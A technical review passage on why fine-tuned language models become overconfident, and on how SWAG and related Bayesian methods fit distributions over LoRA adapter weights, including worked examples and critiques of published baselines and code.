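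| Dataset | Training run | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,000 steps | 78.7% | 16.1 | 0.99 |
| | best validation checkpoint | 77.7% | 9.8 | 0.71 |
| | SWAG paper's baseline | 77.9% | 9.1 | 0.68 |
| ARC-Easy | 5,000 steps | 84.7% | 13.4 | 1.26 |
| | best validation checkpoint | 85.2% | 8.9 | 0.54 |
| | SWAG paper's baseline | 78.3% | 8.3 | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5,000 steps | 66.3% | 31.0 | 3.28 |
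| | best validation checkpoint | 64.9% | 26.1 | 1.64 |
| | SWAG paper's baseline | 57.8% | 30.3 | 1.14 |

Onal and colleagues do not report the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs or stopping rule for this baseline, so we can only infer the cause. On OpenBookQA, choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy was enough to give Yang and colleagues' model almost the same accuracy, ECE and NLL as this baseline. The simplest explanation is that Onal and colleagues trained for less time or with smaller steps.

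In the ARC results, too, the less overconfident baseline is 6 to 9 points less accurate, as one would expect if training ended before the adapter had learned all it could. The two groups tested on different questions, because Yang and colleagues used the validation splits. But chance error on the 570 ARC-Easy validation questions is only about 1.5 points, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

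The studies may also differ in numerical precision. Onal and colleagues fine-tuned in 16-bit precision. Yang and colleagues seem to have stored the frozen model at lower precision, because they report using between 8 and 11 gigabytes of memory, and Llama 2's weights take up about 13 at 16 bits each. There is no obvious reason why lower precision would make the model more confident.

The ECE of 30.3 for the milder baseline on ARC-Challenge is probably an error and is best ignored. It is a mean over three runs with a standard error of 19.4, which is possible only if at least one run had an ECE above 66 points. Overconfidence alone can give a model with 58% accuracy an ECE of at most 42 points. The NLL and Brier score also barely varied between the same runs. The NLL is the more reliable measure here, and it is about a third of its value at 5,000 steps.

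Choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy does not always reduce overconfidence. On Winogrande M it gave an NLL of 2.43, compared with 1.51 at 5,000 steps, and on BoolQ it raised the ECE from 4.0 to 7.4 points. On both datasets the most accurate checkpoint may have come later in training, when the logits had grown further.

Overconfidence therefore depends on the training recipe as much as on the model or the dataset, which affects how much credit a correction deserves. An ECE of 6 on OpenBookQA would be 10 points below one baseline but 3 points below the other. Onal and colleagues compared their method with Laplace-LoRA, a rival Bayesian method, using results copied from Yang and colleagues' paper. Those results started from the more overconfident adapters, so it is safer to judge each method against the baseline in its own paper.

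### What post-training does to calibration

Base models, which have had only pretraining, tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Developers turn them into chat models by post-training, which usually means instruction tuning on example conversations followed by training on human preferences. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how much post-training worsens calibration.

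They tested six models from three families on the same MMLU exam questions in three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned model with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with the chat template, the formatting that marks user and assistant text. In all three, they read confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned, plain prompt | ECE, instruction-tuned, chat template |
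|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training added 13.1 points of ECE on average and the template another 2.7, so most of the increase came from the change in the weights. Accuracy improved at both stages. Confidence was also measured as the probability a model gave to the word "true" when asked whether a given answer was correct. By this measure, average ECE again rose sharply with post-training, from 9.6 to 27.2 points, but the template lowered it for three of the six models.

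The reported ECE values may not follow the paper's own definition, which covers the probabilities of all four options. Under that definition, a model that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of half its error rate, or 21 points for the Gemma 3 4B chat model. The reported value is 42, which matches the full error rate, so the table may cover only the chosen answers. Comparisons between the three conditions are valid under either definition.

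Calibration also worsens on free-form answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 on trivia questions, using the average probability of the generated tokens as confidence. The post-trained version was worse calibrated in every family. Checkpoints released from successive stages of Olmo 2's post-training showed that each stage harmed calibration.

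They then passed the post-trained model's answers through the base model and used the base model's probabilities instead. The answers stayed the same, but ECE on the trivia questions fell from 17 to 3 points for Llama, from 34 to 11 for Qwen and from 21 to 3 for Olmo. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, it fell by a similar amount but was still between 23 and 32 points. So a base model's probabilities are better calibrated, but not reliable on every kind of question.

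Post-training uses far more than a few thousand examples and partly different objectives, so these numbers do not measure the effect of small-scale fine-tuning. They do indicate that base models are usually well calibrated, and that a chat model may have lost much of that calibration before someone fine-tunes it.

Earlier methods also tried to preserve what a model gains from pretraining. Yang and colleagues describe a method by He, Chen and Zhu (2023) that penalised the fine-tuned model when its output probabilities moved away from the pretrained model's, and also penalised large values in the final embedding vector. The method relied on predicting masked words, which restricted it to models like BERT. Mixout, an even earlier technique, randomly reset weights to their pretrained values during training.

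### Confidence that moves without the answers improving

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs, can also change the model's confidence for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* studied this by comparing the change in a model's confidence in an output with the change in the output's quality.

For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, the study classed 51% of the changes after the first epoch as moves towards overconfidence, in which confidence rose and quality fell. Another 12% went the other way. In one example, the model first answered correctly that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it gave the opposite answer with a confidence of 0.70.

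The study also looked at pairs of outputs where the better one had the higher confidence at one epoch and the lower confidence at the next. In some pairs, the same output was better at both epochs, and only the order of their confidences had changed. For two small models, BART and Flan-T5, up to 99.9% of such pairs included an output whose confidence had moved in the wrong direction while its quality stayed exactly the same.

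One suggested cause is that confidence partly reflects how closely an output resembles the training data. In the study, outputs more similar to the training set got higher confidence on question answering and mathematics, but the relationship was weak, and most of the change in confidence remains unexplained.

The direction of the change is also hard to predict. Of the 216 combinations, 43 got significantly worse at ranking good outputs above bad ones and 47 got significantly better. In 35 of 72 cases, fine-tuning made confidence less useful for picking out correct answers to questions about common misconceptions. For free-form text, the evidence is a better reason to recheck how well confidence tracks quality after fine-tuning than to expect it to get worse.

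### Training on what the model already knows

The content of the training examples matters even when their number stays the same. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted OpenBookQA questions into "known" and "unknown" by sampling an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B's answers several times before fine-tuning it. They then fine-tuned the model separately on six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known.

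Calibration got worse as the fine-tuning set included more known questions, on OpenBookQA and on two other question sets. Replacing just a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made it worse. Accuracy followed no clear pattern.

During training on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. Average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. During training on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. At step 600, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% of the time, compared with 77% after training on known questions.

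One would expect this from logit growth, which can start immediately on questions the model already answers correctly, but on questions it gets wrong, the early training steps go toward changing the answer.

Removing known questions is not a dependable cure, however. Deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge and worsened it on OpenBookQA.

The finding matters more as models improve, because they can already answer more of the questions in any training set. A Qwen3 model that answers 91% of ARC-Challenge correctly before fine-tuning would be trained almost entirely on questions it could already answer. Its ECE could still look low, because a model that is wrong 9% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9 percentage points on average.

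### Model size and adapter rank

Larger models usually have a lower ECE after fine-tuning, but mostly because they make fewer mistakes. In the MMLU experiment, post-training added 32 points of ECE to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and 12 to the 27-billion one, and ECE also rose less for the larger model in the other two families. Dividing ECE by the error rate removes most of this advantage. With the plain prompt, the ratio is 89% for the smaller Gemma and 87% for the larger, and 38% and 37% for the two Llama models. Only Qwen3 improved clearly with size, from 79% to 63%.

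Yang and colleagues fine-tuned adapters on two sizes of RoBERTa. Excluding WNLI, which the smaller model failed to learn, the larger model was more accurate on all five remaining tasks, by an average of 5 points. Mean ECE hardly changed, at 12.3 points for the smaller model and 11.9 for the larger, because confidence rose almost as much as accuracy. On MRPC and WiC, the larger model was more accurate but had worse NLL.

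The most extreme result is on WNLI, which has only about 600 training examples. After about 250 passes, the smaller RoBERTa got 22.5% of the two-option questions right, far below chance, with an ECE of 66.7 points. Its mean confidence was therefore close to 90%.

There is less evidence on small-data fine-tuning of larger models. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that their method calibrated models of 7 to 30 billion parameters better than ordinary adapters did. This implies that ordinary fine-tuning left some miscalibration even in the largest of these models.

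Increasing adapter rank follows the same pattern as increasing model size. In the log anomaly detector from *Too Sure to Be Safe*, a higher rank reduced the number of mistakes but not the model's confidence in them, and ECE and the Brier score stayed almost constant. The same study varied the size of a simpler neural network. ECE was close to zero at every size, but the larger versions were more confident in their errors. ECE can be very low even when a model is certain of every error, provided errors are rare.

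Low-rank adapters are better calibrated than fully fine-tuned models on some tasks but not others. *HypeLoRA* found that adapters were better calibrated on QNLI and MNLI, two GLUE tasks with over 100,000 training examples each, while full fine-tuning was better calibrated on SST-2 and RTE. Of these four tasks, only RTE, with about 2,500 examples, resembles the small-data case.

Adapters help image models more. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) trained a vision transformer to sort photographs into 100 classes. The ordinary network had an ECE of 14.5 points, while the version with a rank-8 adapter had an ECE of 1.4 points and was 3 points more accurate. On about 8,000 images of skin lesions, the adapter reduced ECE only from 13.9 to 8.5 points and lowered accuracy by about a point. The adapter helped less on this smaller dataset, which is still more than ten times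 the size of a 640-example dataset used to fine-tune a language model.

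## How SWAG builds a distribution over adapter weights

SWAG produces many slightly different adapters from a single fine-tuning run by keeping the learning rate high enough near the end that the weights keep moving. It averages these weights to find the centre of a Gaussian, then samples adapters from that Gaussian and averages their predictions. The two averaging steps affect confidence differently.

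### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

Suppose three models give option A of a two-option question probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.21. The third model prefers option B with a confidence of 0.79, so the models' average confidence in their own choices is 0.79. Averaging their predictions gives A a probability of 0.60. On another question, where all three models prefer A with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, both averages are 0.98.

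Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the models' weights instead of their predictions, which produces a single model with a single prediction. In the example, the logit of A minus the logit of B is 4.60, 0.41 and −1.32 in the three models. If this difference depended linearly on the weights, the model with the averaged weights would have the average difference, 1.23, and would give A a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.60 from averaging the predictions.

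A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. Let the gap vary between models with mean $\bar m$ and variance $v$, and let $\bar p$ be the probability that corresponds to $\bar m$. Expanding the softmax to second order gives

$$\text{average of the predictions} \;\approx\; \bar p - \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)(2\bar p-1)$$

The correction lowers any probability above 0.5. With a mean gap of 2 and a variance of 1, the probability falls from 0.88 at the mean gap to 0.84 after averaging. But the factor $1-\bar p$ makes the correction tiny when the model is nearly certain. With a mean gap of 10 and the same variance, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.99993. Lowering it to 0.84 would require a standard deviation of about 10, as large as the gap. The adapters that Yang and colleagues trained on the small Winogrande set had gaps of roughly that size on their wrong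 answers, so a little random variation in the weights would barely change their confidence.

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced SWA and derived a more general version of this comparison. Write each set of weights as $w_i = w_{\text{SWA}} + \Delta_i$, where $w_{\text{SWA}}$ is the average. For a predicted probability $f$,

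$$f(w_i) = f(w_{\text{SWA}}) + \nabla f(w_{\text{SWA}}) \cdot \Delta_i + O(\|\Delta_i\|^2)$$

The deviations $\Delta_i$ sum to zero, so the middle term disappears from the average. The prediction of the averaged weights therefore differs from the average of the predictions only by order $\Delta^2$, while the individual models' predictions differ from one another by order $\Delta$.

They checked this on an image classifier, using models collected along one training run. The averaged weights gave the same label as the averaged predictions on 95.3% of test images, while consecutive models in the run agreed on at most 87.3%. The probabilities matched less well, with a typical distance of 0.079 between the two sets of class probabilities, compared with 0.126 between consecutive models. SWA is therefore a good substitute for averaging predictions when only the predicted label matters, but a poorer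 one when confidence matters, because it omits the second-order term that contains the reduction in confidence.

The purpose of averaging weights is to improve accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues found that training at a constant learning rate moves the weights around the edge of a region of good solutions, and that their average lies nearer the middle. In one run at a fixed rate, the individual models reached about 65% accuracy on a 100-class image task, while a model using the average of their weights reached 81.7%.

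With a low-rank adapter, SWA averages the matrices $A$ and $B$ separately. The product of the averages, $\bar B \bar A$, is not the average of the products:

$$\overline{BA} = \bar B \bar A + \overline{\Delta_B\,\Delta_A}$$

The last term is again second-order, so it is small if the weights have not moved far. Averaging the matrices also preserves the limit on rank. If each adapter has rank at most 8, so does $\bar B \bar A$, whereas the average of five products could have rank 40.

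### The algorithm

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced SWAG in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. It extends SWA by fitting a distribution around SWA's averaged weights. The steps for an adapter are as follows.

1. Fine-tune the adapter in the ordinary way until it performs the task well. This is the burn-in.
2. Set a constant learning rate and continue training.
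3. At the end of each epoch, take a snapshot $\theta_i$ of all the adapter weights.
4. Update the running mean of the weights and the running mean of their squares, weight by weight:

$$\bar\theta_i = \frac{(i-1)\,\bar\theta_{i-1} + \theta_i}{i}, \qquad \overline{\theta^2}_i = \frac{(i-1)\,\overline{\theta^2}_{i-1} + \theta_i^2}{i}$$

5. Store the deviation $D_i = \theta_i - \bar\theta_i$, and delete the oldest one when there are more than $K$.
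6. After $T$ snapshots, take the final running mean as $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$, put the last $K$ deviations side by side as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$, and compute the covariance:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \text{diag}\bigl(\overline{\theta^2} - \theta_{\text{SWA}}^2\bigr), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{\hat D \hat D^\top}{K-1}, \qquad \Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)$$

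7. Draw $S$ adapters from the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\theta_{\text{SWA}}, \Sigma)$.
8. Run the model once with each sampled adapter, apply the softmax each time, and average the $S$ sets of probabilities.

The order within step 8 matters because averaging the logits before applying the softmax would give 0.77 in the example above, the same result as averaging the weights in a linear model.

The burn-in varies in length. Maddox and colleagues began collecting snapshots after 160 of 300 epochs when training on small images. *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues, 2025) used 10 or 25 epochs before applying SWAG to adapters for RoBERTa-large. A longer burn-in gives the logits more time to grow, and the snapshots then produce large logits regardless of the Gaussian fitted to them.

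The constant learning rate keeps the snapshots apart. An ordinary schedule lowers the rate towards zero, which brings the weights nearly to rest, and the last few snapshots would be almost identical. The rate also determines how wide the Gaussian is. Consider a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, trained in steps of size $\eta$ on gradients with random noise of variance $s^2$. Its variance settles at

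$$\text{Var}(\theta) = \frac{\eta\, s^2}{h\,(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta\, s^2}{2h}$$

Halving a small learning rate therefore roughly halves the variance, so in this simple case, choosing the learning rate also sets how uncertain the model will be. Maddox and colleagues recommend choosing the rate by its NLL on a validation set, although they list not needing validation data as an advantage of SWAG over temperature scaling.

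Their pseudocode also initialises the running means with the weights from the end of burn-in, which in effect adds an extra snapshot. This hardly matters with 140 snapshots, but with five, the starting weights make up a sixth of the average.

### A two-weight example

If a model has only two weights and its three snapshots are (1.0, 0.0), (1.2, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.2), the mean is (1, 0). In each snapshot, both weights differ from their means by the same amount, so their correlation is 1.

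For the diagonal part, the mean of the squares is 1.027 for the first weight and 0.027 for the second. Subtracting the squared means, 1 and 0, leaves a variance of 0.027 for each. For the low-rank part, take deviations from the final mean: (0, 0), (0.2, 0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2). With $K = 3$, the sum of their outer products divided by 2 has 0.04 in every position. Then

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 0.027 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.027 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.040 & 0.040 \\ 0.040 & 0.040 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.033 & 0.020 \\ 0.020 & 0.033 \end{pmatrix}$$

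The correlation is now 0.020/0.033 = 0.6. Maddox and colleagues halve the sum because both parts contain the variance of each weight, so the sum counts it twice. But only the low-rank part contains covariances, so halving leaves the variances about right and cuts the covariances roughly in half. When $K = T$ and the deviations are taken from the final mean, a perfect correlation becomes $T/(2T-1)$, which is 0.6 for three snapshots, 0.56 for five and close to 0.5 for many.

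Losing the correlation changes which adapters SWAG samples. In all three snapshots, the first weight exceeded the second by exactly 1. Under SWAG's Gaussian, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.16. The sampled models therefore vary in a direction the training run never moved in, and if the loss rises steeply in that direction, some of them will perform poorly.

The algorithm uses the running mean, which changes the result again. The running means after each snapshot are (1, 0), (1.1, 0.1) and (1, 0), and the snapshots' deviations from them are (0, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.2, −0.2). Each entry of the low-rank part falls from 0.04 to 0.025, and the correlation falls to 0.48. The result now also depends on the order of the snapshots. If (1.0, 0.0) came last instead of first, each entry would be 0.02.

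The first deviation is always zero in this version because the first snapshot is its own mean. These effects fade as snapshots accumulate, but they are not negligible after only a few epochs. Storing the last $K$ snapshots instead of their deviations, then subtracting the final mean from each, would take the same space and avoid the problem.

### Drawing adapters and setting the scale

Sampling does not require the full covariance matrix. Maddox and colleagues draw two sets of independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ with one entry per weight and $z_2$ with $K$ entries, and compute

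$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{\text{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2$$

The $z_1$ term adds independent noise to every weight. The $z_2$ term adds a random mixture of the stored deviations, which moves all the weights together. In the two-weight example with deviations from the final mean, let $z_1$ = (0.5, −1.0) and $z_2$ = (0.3, 1.0, 0.5). The independent noise is (0.058, −0.115) and the shared movement is (0.05, 0.05), so the sampled model has weights (1.11, −0.07).

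If the two parts of the covariance have about the same total variance, a sampled adapter is typically about as far from the mean as the snapshots were. Sampling thus gives up some of the central position that SWA gained by averaging the snapshots' weights. Any one sample may be a worse model than the mean, and SWAG relies on averaging predictions across samples to make up for it.

Multiplying the covariance by a scale factor widens or narrows the distribution. At a scale of zero, every sample equals the mean. The README for *swag-lora*, fortuinlab's code for applying SWAG to adapters, gives this setting for evaluating plain SWA. Onal and colleagues describe the scale as a way to trade accuracy against calibration.

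The meaning of a given scale depends on the software. Maddox and colleagues found that a scale of 0.5 worked best for an image classifier, which they attributed to variances being counted twice. This 0.5 is the factor of one half already in the formula. *Source code for torch_uncertainty.methods.swag*, from the open-source library TorchUncertainty, is adapted from their code and follows the same convention. It multiplies the unhalved sum by the scale, so 0.5 reproduces the published covariance and 1.0 doubles it.

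Onal and colleagues include the factor of one half in their formula and report a scale of 1.0. Their software is adapted from the official code. If it keeps that code's convention, their sampled adapters spread about 41% further from the mean than the printed formula implies. The paper doesn't specify whether the software keeps this convention, so anyone reproducing the results should check.

TorchUncertainty's code departs from the published method in two other ways that would matter for adapters. First, it draws a new $z_2$ for each weight matrix, while the formula uses one $z_2$ for the whole model. This removes correlations between matrices, including those between the $A$ and $B$ of the same layer, whose product determines the change to the model. Second, it divides the low-rank part by the maximum number of stored deviations minus one, even when the run has produced fewer. With the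 default maximum of 20 and only five snapshots, the low-rank part is about a fifth of its proper size. Two studies that report using SWAG may therefore have sampled from rather different distributions.

Drawing more samples makes the average more precise. If the probability of an answer varies between sampled adapters with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 15 of them has a standard error of about 0.08. For an image classifier, Maddox and colleagues needed about three samples to match the NLL of SWA and about 30 for a stable accuracy. Image classifiers with batch normalisation also need a pass over training data after each draw to recompute the normalisation statistics. Llama and RoBERTa do not use batch normalisation, so they do not need this step.

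### Several runs: MultiSWA and MultiSWAG

All the snapshots in SWAG come from one run, so they lie in one basin, a connected region of weights with low loss. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that this is a serious limitation. They expect weights from the same basin to make more similar predictions than weights from different basins, and sets of weights that make nearly the same predictions are redundant in a model average, even if the weights themselves are far apart.

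They illustrate this with a small regression problem for which they could compute the Bayesian prediction almost exactly. Averaging independently trained networks approximated that prediction well, and adding more networks improved the approximation. They also tested variational inference with independent weights, a Gaussian method confined to one basin. It gave predictions that were far too certain in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples hardly helped. Because the experiment didn't test SWAG, it supports the general argument but doesn't measure how much SWAG itself misses.

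They proposed MultiSWAG as a remedy. It trains $M$ models independently, fits a SWAG Gaussian to each, and samples from all of them:

$$q(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{N}\bigl(\theta;\ \theta_{\text{SWA}}^{(m)},\ \Sigma^{(m)}\bigr)$$

MultiSWA uses only the $M$ means and averages their predictions, which requires $M$ model evaluations per question. Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 samples from each Gaussian for MultiSWAG, so three runs meant 60 evaluations. Training takes about as long as it does for an ordinary ensemble of $M$ models.

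Both methods average the runs' predictions rather than their weights, because averaging weights from separate runs can erase what the runs learned. Changing the sign of every entry in both $A$ and $B$ leaves the product $BA$ unchanged, so two runs could learn exactly the same correction with matrices of opposite sign. Averaging those matrices would give zero. Within a single run, the weights move gradually from one snapshot to the next, so averaging snapshots is unlikely to cause this problem.

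Wilson and Izmailov also call the neglect of disagreement between models "the fundamental reason for miscalibration". That claim is too strong for fine-tuning on small datasets because it leaves out logit growth. When every run makes the same error, averaging models from more basins does not correct the overconfidence that logit growth causes.

### Settings for language models

Onal and colleagues applied these methods to Llama 2 7B. They fitted the Gaussian only to the adapter weights and kept the pretrained weights fixed.

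| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Adapter | rank 8, $\alpha$ = 16, dropout 0.1 |
| Adapted matrices | attention queries and values, and the output head |
| Learning rate for snapshots | constant, half the maximum used in fine-tuning |
| Adapters sampled | 15 |
| Scale | 1.0 |
| Members in MultiSWA, MultiSWAG and ordinary ensembles | 5 |

They tried several learning-rate schedules before choosing a constant one. The paper does not report the length of the burn-in, the number of snapshots or the value of $K$. It is also unclear whether MultiSWAG used 15 samples in total or 15 from each of its five members, which would make 75.

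The example command in fortuinlab's README fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on OpenBookQA with a learning rate of 0.0006, starts SWAG at epoch 8 with a learning rate of 0.0001, and saves the result five epochs later. The SWAG learning rate is a sixth of the fine-tuning rate, not half, so the command may not match the published experiments.

If it does indicate the usual length, the Gaussian is estimated from about five snapshots. Even if these were independent draws from a normal distribution, a variance estimated from five values would have a standard error of about 70% of the true variance. Snapshots from consecutive epochs are not independent, so the real error is probably larger. The low-rank part can span at most five directions in a space of several million dimensions. All other variation in the sampled adapters comes from the independent noise.

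Training continues while SWAG collects snapshots. An adapter trained for five more epochs at a fairly high learning rate has had more opportunity to learn the task and to enlarge its logits than one that stopped at epoch 8. A comparison between SWAG and a point estimate is therefore cleanest when both have trained for the same number of epochs.

### Storage

For each trained weight, SWAG stores a running mean, a running mean of squares and $K$ deviations, or $K+2$ numbers in total. Marszałek and colleagues report that a rank-8 adapter for RoBERTa-large has 0.8 million weights, for which SWAG stores 9.4 million numbers with $K$ = 10 and 5.5 million with $K$ = 5.

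For the roughly six million adapter weights that Yang and colleagues report for Llama 2 7B, SWAG with $K$ = 10 would store 72 million numbers, or about 290 megabytes at 32 bits each. Five-member MultiSWAG would take about 1.4 gigabytes. Applying SWAG to all 7 billion weights of the model would take about 336 gigabytes, so restricting it to the adapter makes the method practical at this size. The stored statistics don't have to be kept in GPU memory during training.

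A smaller $K$ saves space but discards information about how weights vary together. Leaving out the low-rank part gives SWAG-Diagonal, which stores only two numbers per weight. On images, Maddox and colleagues found the full version generally better calibrated, though not for every network. Marszałek and colleagues found that SWAG on RoBERTa adapters got worse as $K$ fell, and ECE rose markedly at $K$ = 2 on two text classification tasks. They obtained good results with small $K$ by training a much smaller matrix between frozen versions of $A$ and $B$. This reduced the total at rank 8 and $K$ = 10 to 74,000 numbers.

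## How close the SWAG distribution is to a true posterior

SWAG's Gaussian approximates the posterior only if training visits weights roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. A theory of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gives conditions under which this happens, but fine-tuning adapters on a few hundred examples violates most of them.

### Training noise as a sampler

At a constant learning rate, the random choice of examples in each batch keeps the weights moving around a minimum of the loss. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) treats this movement as a way of drawing samples. The paper's loss is the negative log of the likelihood times the prior, divided by the number of examples, so its minimum is the peak of the posterior.

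Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the minimum, and let $C$ be the covariance of the gradient from one example. With learning rate $\eta$, batch size $b$ and $N$ training examples, the weights settle into a Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies the equation on the left. The posterior covariance is on the right.

$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{b}\,C \qquad\qquad \Sigma_{\text{posterior}} = \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}$$

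For a single weight with curvature $h$ and gradient variance $c$, SGD with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $b$ has stationary variance $\eta c/(2bh)$, and the posterior given $N$ training examples has variance $1/(Nh)$. These are equal when $\eta = 2b/(Nc)$, so with one weight, SGD at that learning rate samples exactly from the posterior.

With many weights, the same learning rate has to work for every direction. If the model is correct and the dataset is large, $C$ equals $H$, and the solution is $\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2b} I$. SGD then spreads equally in all directions, whereas the posterior is narrow where the loss is steep and wide where it is flat. For example, with 640 examples and two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the posterior variances are 0.0016 and 0.16. The learning rate that Mandt and colleagues derive as the best compromise gives a variance of 0.0031 in both directions,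 which is twice the posterior variance in the steep direction and one-fiftieth of it in the flat one. SGD therefore understates the uncertainty in the flat directions, which the data constrain least.

Multiplying each step by the inverse of the full noise covariance removes this error and, under the theory's assumptions, gives samples from the exact posterior. Mandt and colleagues tested this on small regression problems, measuring the mismatch by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For wine ratings predicted from 11 features, the divergence was 18.7 with plain SGD and 0.7 with the full correction. For protein data with 8 features, it was 1,001 with plain SGD and 1.8 with the full correction. Using only the diagonal of the noise covariance takes less computation but helped much less, giving 14.0 for the wine data and 678 for the protein data. The full correction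 is impractical for adapters because the matrix has a row and a column for every weight.

The same paper describes another way to approximate posterior samples, by averaging the weights over each full pass through the data and using each average as one sample. When the model is correct, these averages have approximately the posterior covariance. SWAG instead stores the weights at the end of each pass, so this result does not cover its snapshots.

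### Testing the assumptions on adapters

The theory assumes that the loss is close to quadratic around a minimum, that the gradient noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance, that the steps are small, and that training has run long enough to settle.

Maddox and colleagues tested some of the theory's assumptions on image classifiers. At the end of training, the Hessian of one network had eigenvalues from −272 to 3,580. The negative values mean the loss still curved downwards in some directions, so the weights were not at a minimum. But the total gradient noise stayed almost constant while SWAG collected snapshots, as the theory requires.

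Adapters can violate the quadratic assumption in two further ways. Once an adapter answers every training example correctly, larger logits keep lowering the loss, so without weight decay there may be no minimum to settle around. The loss also has exactly flat directions, because multiplying $B$ by any invertible 8 × 8 matrix and $A$ by its inverse leaves $BA$ unchanged. This gives 64 flat directions for each weight matrix that has a rank-8 adapter. A penalty on the squared size of the weights removes 36 of them but not the 28 rotations, which leave the size unchanged.

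The assumption that gradient noise is Gaussian relies on the central limit theorem, which needs many examples per batch, but Yang and colleagues use only four. The gradient from a two-option question is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. Well-fitted examples therefore contribute almost nothing, and a few hard ones supply most of the noise. The noise also shrinks as the fit improves instead of staying constant. At any one setting of the weights, the random choice among 640 examples can produce noise in at most 639 of about six million directions, though dropout adds some more. The posterior is as wide as the prior in directions that the data do not constrain at all.

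In an extreme case, SWAG can have zero variance even though the true posterior is wide. Suppose a model has one weight $m$, which is the logit gap on each of 640 training questions, all answered correctly, and the prior on $m$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Every example gives the same gradient, so random batches add no noise and SGD stops at the peak of the posterior, where $m$ is about 8.9. All later snapshots are identical, so SWAG's variance is zero. The true posterior has a mean of about 13 and a standard deviation of about 5.

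The weights also take time to settle. On a quadratic loss, the influence of the starting point along a direction with curvature $h$ fades like $e^{-\eta h t}$ after $t$ steps, so a direction with a hundredth of the curvature needs a hundred times as many steps. Five epochs on 640 examples in batches of four is only 800 steps. If the weights are still drifting, SWAG counts the drift as uncertainty. A weight that moves steadily by $\delta$ per epoch has a variance of $2\delta^2$ over five snapshots, even with no random movement. When the drift comes from logit growth, the sampled adapters differ mainly in the size of their logits, and averaging them does little to lower confidence.

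Even a settled run would supply few independent samples. Mandt and colleagues argue that no method of this kind can produce more than one per pass through the data, and that estimating a full covariance takes at least as many samples as there are weights. Six million weights would therefore require at least six million passes.

The optimizer is usually different as well. Marszałek et al. and Dubovik et al. train with AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the root of its average squared gradient. According to Mandt et al., the best diagonal correction divides by the noise variance, not its square root. Let $c$ be the variance of the gradient noise for a weight and $h$ the curvature. If each weight behaves independently and noise dominates the gradient, the weight's variance is proportional to $c/h$ under SGD, $\sqrt{c}/h$ under AdamW and $1/h$ in the posterior. With $c = h$, a weight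 with a hundredth of another's curvature should have 100 times its variance, but it has 10 times the variance under AdamW and the same variance under SGD. By this rough calculation, which ignores momentum, AdamW comes closer to the posterior's shape than plain SGD does, though still not very close.

### The learning rate and scale set the width

The posterior variance $1/(Nh)$ quadruples when the dataset shrinks to a quarter of its size, but the SGD variance $\eta c/(2bh)$ does not contain $N$. For the two to match, as the theory requires, the learning rate should be proportional to $b/N$ and therefore rise as the dataset gets smaller.

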